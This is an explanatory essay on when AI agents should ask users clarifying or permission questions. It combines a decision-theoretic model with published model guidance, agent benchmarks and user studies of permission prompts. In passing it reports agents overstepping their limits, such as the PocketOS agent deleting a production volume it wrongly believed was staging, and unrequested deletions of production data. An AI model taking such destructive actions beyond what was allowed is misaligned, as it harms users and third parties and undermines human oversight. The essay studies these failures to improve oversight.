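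The loss is often harder to estimate than the probability. The PocketOS agent underestimated $L$ because it assumed the storage volume belonged to staging, and a formula using that value would have favored going ahead. Checking what a command will affect, for example by listing what is on the volume, can correct $L$ without interrupting the user. An agent should usually do this first, because it takes little effort.

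The catch rate $r$ also falls a little with each trivial prompt because of approval fatigue, so an agent that ignores a prompt's effect on later ones will ask too often. An agent that judges each risk separately can also ask too rarely. A 1% risk of error may look tolerable for one tool call, but over 200 independent calls it becomes an 87% chance of at least one error.

The formulas also assume that the person who answers the agent's question would bear the loss. The car-rental customers affected by the PocketOS deletion had no say in what the agent did. A user who tells an agent to delete a shared branch may give no weight to a colleague's work on it. The agent could count the colleague's loss in $L$, but asking the user doesn't help much if the user ignores that loss.

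Some of these problems are reasons to ask more often, and others are reasons to ask less. Still, the harm from one unnecessary question is limited. In the branch example it wastes a minute, while one unwarranted guess can waste an hour. When an agent has little idea of $p$ or $L$ and the action is hard to undo, it makes sense to lean towards asking or finding a reversible version of the action.

### What developers tell their models

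OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and use them in training. Much of the guidance on asking questions and on side effects can be read as advice about $p$, $L$, $c$ and $r$, though neither company gives the model a formula.

OpenAI added principles for agents to its *Model Spec* in September 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) says the scope should cover which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop to ask. When a request is unclear, the model should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask as appropriate. An agent should lean towards caution, "minimizing expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding. In the notation above, this is the expected loss $(1-p)L$,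 where $L$ covers only irreversible losses.

The same document also says that the model should avoid trivial questions and assume that users want roughly what an average reasonable person would want. OpenAI also warns that if the scope is so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, they could learn to approve everything, which would affect $r$.

Two of OpenAI's examples show how an agent can make it easier to decide whether to act or ask. In the first, a user tells the agent to book everything for a business trip to London. The agent fills half a dozen gaps in the request with assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget that the user never mentioned. It lists them all in one message and asks whether they are right, so it interrupts the user only once.

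In the second, a user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional emails from the last six months. The agent offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Archiving lowers the loss $L$. If a similar change in the branch example cut the loss from 50 minutes to 2, acting without asking would be worth 8.8 minutes and asking would be worth 9, so the agent would hardly need to ask. OpenAI recommends similar measures, such as making a backup or doing a dry run, before irreversible steps.

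OpenAI didn't want the agent to weigh whether to go beyond the agreed scope, though. It had to stay within the scope until the user or developer approved a change, even if going further seemed to be in the user's interest. This rule will sometimes produce a pointless question, but an agent that relied on a calculation instead could overestimate $p$ and wrongly conclude that it needn't ask.

OpenAI published a revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision expands the guidance on side effects and adds a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what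 people want. Such context could raise $p$ without the agent having to ask.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which compares the revision line by line with the previous version, reports that the model should check with people when it predicts that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. For instance, it can warn a user who is about to send an angry email, but it shouldn't act as though the user had already made the choice it predicts. By the same rule, an agent can't skip asking about a deletion because it predicts with 95% confidence that the user would approve.

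The revision also moved the principle on controlling side effects from OpenAI's highest level of authority, which nobody can override, to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes that, according to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. The change seems reasonable when the user bears the loss. Someone who writes "just delete them, don't ask" is saying that interruptions are a burden or that the files are worthless, and is usually in the best position to know. This argument is much weaker when the files belong to someone else.

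Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more weight on explaining its reasons. It asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification where something is genuinely ambiguous. On long autonomous tasks, it acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to reduce that cost, such as posing a question and carrying on with other work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It should take special care with destructive actions, since the moment before one is usually when a pause is most worth its cost. (Whether a question should come earlier in the task is a separate matter.)

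This is close to the threshold rule in words. Continuing to work lowers $c$, reversible choices lower $L$, and Claude should pause where $L$ is highest. The constitution also says that Claude shouldn't take high-stakes autonomous actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Claude has to predict what they would prohibit, so this test works best as a reason to hold back. Claude shouldn't act if it thinks the user would probably say no, but it may still need to ask if it thinks the user would probably say yes.

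Both documents are clearest where the answer is fairly obvious. Mowshowitz's main criticism of OpenAI's new examples is that many have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Decisions are difficult near the threshold for asking, when the agent is fairly sure, a mistake would do moderate damage and the user is busy. Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidance, and it said the same of the 2025 version.

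### How well models choose their questions

Pu and colleagues built their LHAW benchmark partly to see whether agents ask when it helps. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could otherwise do, producing 285 incomplete versions. They ran agents on each version several times to see whether the missing information mattered. Agents always failed on 121 versions, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out what was missing on the other 70. A question about any of those 70 would be a burden with no benefit.

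To choose which pieces to remove, a language model scored each for how badly its absence would hurt and how easily an agent could guess it. The priority of each piece was

$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

This has the same form as $(1-p)L$, so the benchmark concentrates on the gaps an agent most ought to ask about. Ordinary requests probably contain a larger share of harmless gaps.

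The researchers then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, which had the missing details and answered only questions about them. The table shows the percentage of tasks in one of the three sets that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | One piece missing | One missing, could ask | Two pieces missing | Two missing, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
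| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Every model did better when it could ask, but none matched its score with full instructions. That comparison is slightly unfair to Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, because the researchers kept only tasks that these three could complete, which guaranteed them scores of 100 with full instructions. But the user was always available and knew the answers, so much of the remaining gap must come from agents that didn't ask, asked about the wrong thing or misused the reply.

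Questions helped more when two pieces were missing than when one was. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more to tell. That doesn't fully explain why four of the five models also ended up with higher scores when two pieces were missing. Perhaps a bigger gap is easier to notice. But the two groups contain different versions of the tasks, so the difference could also be due to chance.

The researchers measured efficiency as gain per question, which is the gain in success divided by the number of questions. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, while the Gemini models asked too few. These models are about a year old, so current ones may behave differently. Gain per question also averages over all of an agent's questions, whereas the threshold concerns the next one. An agent could ask one excellent question and four useless ones and still have a respectable average.

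Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and lost trust as the drawbacks of asking a question, and say that an ideal agent would ask when the expected value of the information outweighs them. But they measured the value and the number of questions separately and left combining them to future work, so their results can't show how many questions would have been right.

*HiL-Bench* (2026) scores the choice of questions more directly. Its tasks, in programming and database queries, contain obstacles such as missing or contradictory information, which agents discover only as they work. The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that address a real obstacle) with recall (the share of obstacles the agent asks about):

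$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. If a task has four obstacles, an agent might ask 20 questions, only four of which are useful, one for each obstacle. Its recall is perfect but its precision is 0.2, so it scores 0.33. An agent that asks four questions and finds two of the obstacles scores 0.5.

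When leading models had to decide for themselves whether to ask for missing information, they recovered only part of the performance they had with full information. Some never noticed that anything was missing, while others noticed and carried on without asking. The skill seems trainable, since rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for better questions improved both its questions and its success on the tasks. But the Ask-F1 metric counts every obstacle equally, so an agent gets as much credit for asking about a file format as for asking which database it is about to delete.

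CLEAT, the training method from the flight example, comes closest to the decision theory. At a given point in a task, the researchers run the agent forward several times after asking a particular question, and several times without forcing it to ask. The difference in average results is the value of that question:

$$g_{\pi}(h,z) = Q^{\pi}(h,z) - V^{\pi}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $z$ is what the question is about, and $\pi$ is the agent's current way of behaving. $Q$ is the expected result after asking, and $V$ is the expected result of letting the agent continue, including any questions it would have asked on its own. A small second model learns to predict this difference, and the agent asks only when the prediction is positive.

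Howard's theory assumes a decision maker who makes the best use of every answer. CLEAT instead measures what an answer is worth to a particular agent, which may ignore or misuse it. That value changes as the agent improves, so CLEAT keeps measuring it during training. In all six comparisons, updating the predictions gave better average results than freezing them.

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings the researchers tried. Its largest lead over the next-best method was 13.2 percentage points, on a travel-planning task.

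The methods it beat include three that ask whenever some estimate crosses a threshold. One, VoI-Gate, uses the estimated value of information. It raised the model's score on the travel task from 26.7% to 49.2%, but lowered it on another task in the same benchmark from 49.1% to 39.0%. A second threshold method lowered the score on that other task to 20.3%. Even a sensible threshold can therefore make an agent perform worse when the estimate is poor.

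CLEAT gets its better estimates in training by replaying the same moment many times with a simulated user whose goal is known, which is impossible with a real user and a real database. Its predictions also depend on which losses the training tasks contain. An agent that has never encountered a damaging deletion in training has had little chance to learn to ask before making one.

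## At what point in a task should the agent ask?

A user's answer is usually less useful the later it arrives. Suppose a user asks for a quarterly report without saying whether the quarters are fiscal or calendar. If the agent asks at its second step, it can build the right table from the start. After 30 actions, the question still takes the user only a few seconds to answer, but the agent has to throw away much of its work. The example comes from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which measures how quickly answers lose their value.

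### Commitment to a wrong guess

As an agent works, more of its actions come to depend on what it assumed about the missing fact, and it can't take all of them back. Gulati and colleagues express this as

$$V_d(t) \le V_d(0)\,\big(1 - C_d(t)\big)$$

where $d$ is the kind of information that is missing (goal, input, constraint or context). $V_d(0)$ is the value of the answer before the agent starts, and $V_d(t)$ is its value at time $t$. $C_d(t)$ is the committed share, meaning the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. If 60% of the work depends on a wrong guess, the answer can be worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. It may be worth less than that if the agent struggles to fit it into the work it has already done.

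The definition of the committed share, taken literally, gives odd results early in a task. If the agent's first action depends on the goal, the share is already 100%, so an answer has no value in the model even though the agent has barely begun. The model makes more sense if $C_d(t)$ is a share of the whole task. The model also treats every committed action as lost, but an agent can often redo work such as building a table. A late answer then delays the task but can still save the result.

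The model predicts that answers about goals and context should lose value fastest, because goals and context affect nearly everything the agent does, while an input affects only the steps that use it. It is harder to predict how fast answers about constraints lose value, since an agent may not discover a rule until it has broken it.

### Supplying the answer at different times

Gulati and colleagues tested these predictions on 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW, the benchmark by Pu and colleagues. The tasks cover short jobs with software tools (MCP-Atlas), office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany) and code repair (SWE-Bench Pro).

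A message containing the missing fact arrived partway through the task, much as if the user had volunteered a correction, because the agents couldn't ask questions. It came after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the model typically needed with full instructions. As baselines, the researchers also ran each task with full instructions and without ever supplying the fact. They used four models, one of them only on MCP-Atlas, and made three attempts in each condition, totaling 6,048 runs.

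The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A case is one task paired with one model.

| Missing | Benchmark | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Goal | TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
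| Goal | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input | MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Input | TheAgentCompany | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Input | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | MCP-Atlas | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Constraint | TheAgentCompany | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
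| Constraint | SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task got nearly the full benefit. At 30%, only a quarter of the benefit remained, and by 70% there was none. In one task, the user wanted data in CSV format, but the models defaulted to JSON. When told this at 10%, they produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

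The benefit of an answer fell much more slowly in code repair, where learning the goal 90% of the way through the task still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. MCP-Atlas tasks are short and usually have one correct approach, while a coding agent can rewrite its patch before submitting it. Late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all helped in code repair, so the paper's abstract goes too far when it says that any answer arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking.

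Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task, but the evidence is weak. On MCP-Atlas, an answer 30% or 50% of the way through raised success by only 0.03, or about one case in 28. The decline looks more gradual than for goals largely because there was less to gain. Answers about inputs kept their value better in code repair, but the researchers found no statistically reliable benefit from them at any point. For answers about goals and constraints, they did find a statistically reliable benefit up to 30% of the way through, on tasks where the missing information caused failure.

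For constraints, full instructions made no difference to success on two of the benchmarks, so the timing of an answer couldn't matter much there. Only the code repair results are informative, and they show that later answers helped less but never stopped helping.

These scores measure only task completion, so they don't count any limits the agent broke before it got an answer. An answer about what the agent may do probably loses value faster than the table suggests.

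### When agents ask by themselves

In a further 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany, models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although every model was warned in the prompt that the task might lack critical information and instructed to ask for missing details.

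It's less clear how much the delay harmed their results. In the main experiment, timing had no reliable effect for goals on this benchmark, where agents mostly failed even with full instructions. GPT-5.2 asked earlier and more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%.

All of these models date from 2025. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 100 software projects modelled on paid freelance jobs. The agent first questions a simulated client, then builds the software with no further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67% of the projects.

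The researchers then let two smaller models keep asking questions while coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. These drops are surprising because both models could still have asked everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The agents also answered less accurately when tested on the requirements, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, a separate phase for questions may make an agent ask more before it commits to anything.

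Even with such a phase, agents stopped asking too soon. When they stopped, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Early questions can't cover everything anyway. In the real client conversations behind the benchmark, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request emerged in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later.

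One prototype, *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026), moves questions earlier still, raising them while the user is writing the request.

### When to look first

An agent that asks immediately may ask for something it could have found itself. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks. In 89.1% of them, the information at issue was available in the environment, in sources such as records and company policy. In the other 10.9%, the user had to supply it. For example, if an airline passenger asks for a later flight, the agent can look up the ticket number and the available seats, but only the passenger knows how much later they want to fly.

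Their method has the agent generate several interpretations of the user's goal and predict its next action under each. It then splits the agent's uncertainty about that action into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = D + W$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the predictions are, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction across the interpretations. $D$ measures how much the interpretations disagree about what to do next, and $W$ is the average uncertainty within each one. When $D$ is high, the agent asks the user. When $D$ is low but $W$ is high, it looks for the answer, and when both are low, it acts.

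If "old branches" could mean either merged or inactive ones, and the agent would delete different branches in each case, $D$ is high. If the user has already said "merged" but the agent doesn't know which branches those are, $W$ is high, and the agent can find out with a Git command. The method considers $D$ first because the goal may determine what the agent needs to look up. It raised success by 4.57 percentage points over the best earlier method, although the small model in the test still completed only 28% of tasks.

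Looking before asking fits the commitment model well, because reading a file or listing branches rarely commits the agent to a guess. On TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues found no wasted work in the first tenth of a run, since opening a browser and finding the right page are useful whatever the answer is. When to ask depends on how much work already relies on the guess, rather than on how many steps the agent has taken.

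A search can also fail, and each failure makes the next attempt less promising. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate the chance of success after $k$ failed searches as

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the records contain the answer and $\alpha$ is the chance that one search finds it if they do. With $p$ at 0.6 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the fourth only 8%. At some point the agent should give up and ask, and that point comes later if interrupting the user is costly.

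They also find that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. For example, an agent that still has shipping costs to calculate can ask the purchasing manager about the latest acceptable delivery date and do the calculations while it waits. It can also search for the date whenever the manager is unavailable, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search for the answer before asking.

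In one example, allowing withdrawal cut the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though it raised the chance from 50% to 75% that the manager would have to answer. The model assumes that searches and answers are always correct and that the agent knows which work doesn't depend on the missing fact. If the agent is wrong about which work that is, it is again committing itself to a guess.

OpenAI similarly recommends Codex's plan mode for complex or ambiguous tasks. In this mode, the agent gathers context and asks clarifying questions before it starts coding.

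### Checks during a long task

An agent can't ask about a wrong assumption it hasn't noticed, but a user who checks the work partway through may catch it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat when to check as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, the participants usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

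In their model, a mistake spoils every later step until the user catches it. If the user has verified step $i$ and will next check at step $j$, the expected time to finish is

$$T(i,j) = t_{check} + P_{ok}\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\,\big(R_m + T^*(m-1)\big)$$

Here $P_{ok}$ is the chance that every step since the last check was correct, and $P_m$ is the chance that the first mistake came at step $m$. $R_m$ is the time needed to find that mistake, correct it and redo the work, and $T^*$ is the shortest expected time from a given verified step. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best set of checks.

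The researchers tried these schedules with 48 people supervising a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Thirty-nine preferred checks during the task, while seven preferred a single check at the end. With checks during the task, the average time per task fell from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%). Nearly all of the gain came from tasks where the mistake came early, in which checks cut the time by about 29%. Checks cut the time by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Every trial in this comparison contained a mistake, so checks would save less time with an agent that usually gets everything right.

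More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues' model scheduled a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, but only one at the end when they succeeded 99% of the time. Even at 99%, about 15% of such tasks would contain a mistake. A single check at the end may be acceptable when the agent can redo anything it gets wrong, as the model assumes, but it would be reckless if one of the steps deleted a database. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

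### Where to place each question

An agent should ask about the goal before it does any substantial work that depends on the answer, but it can look around first. For the branch request, it should start by listing the branches, which takes seconds and changes nothing. It can then ask whether "old" means the four merged branches or the seven inactive ones. If identifying those groups would require an hour of writing an analysis script, the agent should ask before writing it.

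When an input is missing, the agent should usually search for it briefly before asking. If the search stalls, the agent should ask and carry on with work that doesn't need the input. It shouldn't count on the answer being just as useful halfway through the task.

An agent must settle any open question about the target of an irreversible step before taking it, however late in the task that is. If the agent is about to delete branches from a repository, for example, an instruction to keep the release branches only helps if it arrives before the deletion. Asking for approval just before the command runs also lets the agent name the exact branches, which it could not do at the start. But the agent should raise questions about the goal earlier, because otherwise it may spend an hour preparing the wrong list.

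An agent also can't foresee every irreversible step. The PocketOS agent, for example, decided to delete a volume only after it ran into a problem partway through its task. No sensible question at the start would have covered that deletion, so an agent has to be ready to stop and ask even after the user has answered its questions and approved its plan.

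## How carefully do people decide when they are asked?

A permission prompt protects the user only if the person answering it notices mistakes. The 13.6% catch rate used in the branch example comes from a study of paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026. In other experiments, people stopped between 45% and 66% of the actions they should have stopped. Much of the difference between these rates probably comes from how often something was wrong and what information the prompt included.

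### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company says most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate can't establish that by itself. Let $u$ be the share of prompts for actions the user wouldn't want. As before, $r$ is the chance that the person catches such an action and $f$ is the share of good actions they stop. The approval rate is then

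$$A = (1-u)(1-f) + u(1-r)$$

When nearly every action is harmless, careful and careless people have almost the same approval rate. For example, if 1% of actions are unwanted and both people stop 2% of the good ones, the person who catches every unwanted action approves 97.0% of prompts, and the person who catches only 13.6% of them approves 97.9%.

The rejection rate for plans is better evidence of attention, since it's hard to object to a plan without reading some of it. But a plan covers a whole approach, so it contains more to disagree with than a single command. A user may also reject a sound plan just to add a detail. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore exaggerates how much more carefully users review plans than commands.

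Many users also set their agents to skip prompts. According to Anthropic, nearly half of command-line users had an "allow" rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The company also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of this is sensible, because someone who has approved the same test command forty times learns little from the next prompt. But many of the rules cover far more than that one command.

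*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for example by not showing what a setup script would do. A few reports fall into both groups. A collection of reports can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble, but this one suggests that tired users and uninformative prompts are separate problems.

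### One dangerous command per session

To measure $r$ directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if they did.

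The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to work out how often both or neither did.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

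Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they were not making up for its weaknesses.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would predict this decline, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, which could explain part of it. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Perhaps they had already learned to click through prompts in their ordinary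 work.

The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while announcing that the automated check would become the default. The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than someone working on a company's live database. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people who missed it would have caught a second one or become more careful after a warning.

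The post also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers and the check refused in this study. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The false-block rate matters in practice because people tend to switch off a check that stops too much of their work.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that an automated check is better than constant prompts but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands.

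Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison doesn't rely on an artificial workspace, but users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

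### When people write their own rules

If people tire of answering prompts, they could instead decide in advance what the agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands.

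The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were over-reach, such as reading the user's private messages to fill in some details. Participants used one of three designs:

- With approval of every action, 34 people allowed or denied all 18.
- With automated review, a model had allowed eight of the necessary actions, and 44 people decided the other ten, which included all seven cases of over-reach.
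- With their own rules, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| Design | Over-reach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
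| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less over-reach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. Only the difference from people who approved every action remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup. Necessary actions mostly went ahead in all three designs.

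The rules protected people so little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 over-reach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The rules for private information are the clearest example. No task that day needed any, so "never" would have blocked two kinds of over-reach without interfering with any task. Ten people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 resulting prompts. "Ask" was a reasonable choice, because they couldn't know in advance that there would be no good reason to read their messages that day. But it protects people only if they refuse when the prompt arrives, even though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow"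 and "never".

This group also approved a larger share of the over-reach they saw. The table gives the share of prompts that people approved.

| Over-reach action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
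| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Selection explains part of this difference, because people who wrote a "never" rule didn't see prompts for that category, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less over-reach overall, because that figure includes the actions their "never" rules stopped. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's experiment can't test this, and the designs differed in too many ways to isolate one cause.

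Approving over-reach isn't always a mistake. The assistant had no instruction to call the airport, but most people were happy for it to do so once it asked, and prompts are partly meant to get such permission. Excluding the airport call, people who were asked to approve every action blocked 68% of the over-reach. Some approvals look like lapses, though. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle similar cases. They later approved 24 of the 56 over-reach prompts that matched a case where they had answered "never". They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking.

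### Why the results differ so much

Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the people in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action stopped 59.6% of over-reach. One likely reason is that Yan's participants saw actions they should refuse more often. Over-reach made up 7 of their 18 actions, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. This is an interpretation, since neither study varied the frequency.

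Research on visual search supports this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in simulated baggage or signs of disease in medical images. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Their ability to distinguish targets from other things doesn't reliably change, but they want more evidence before they report one.

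Psychologists measure these separately, as sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

For permission prompts, $H$ is the share of unwanted actions a person stops and $F$ is the share of good actions they stop. The function $z$ converts each share to a position on a normal curve. A higher $c$ means the person is more reluctant to object.

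People asked to approve every action in Yan's study stopped 59.6% of over-reach and 5.9% of necessary actions, which gives a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.8. If they had the same sensitivity but were more reluctant to stop actions, they could stop 13.6% of unwanted actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and about 0.2% of necessary ones. Reluctance alone could therefore explain the difference between the two groups. But if Anthropic's testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, their $d'$ would be only about 0.8, which would mean they were also worse at telling good actions from bad ones. Their refusal rate for harmless prompts is unpublished, but it would help to settle this.

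Permission prompts differ from baggage scans. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with large effects may have inflated the average. The effect was larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Users who approve commands get a weak version of that feedback, since nearly every approved command runs without visible harm. Expertise did not reliably change the effect, so experienced programmers may not be immune.

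Threats were frequent in two other studies. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reported 960 decisions by 80 volunteers about office tasks such as sending documents and buying supplies.

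| Study | Actions to refuse | Caught | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |

People caught far more of the bad actions in the three studies where such actions were common. The game's players did so while judging shell commands, as Anthropic's testers presumably did, so it is less likely that Yan's participants did better only because they read plain-language descriptions.

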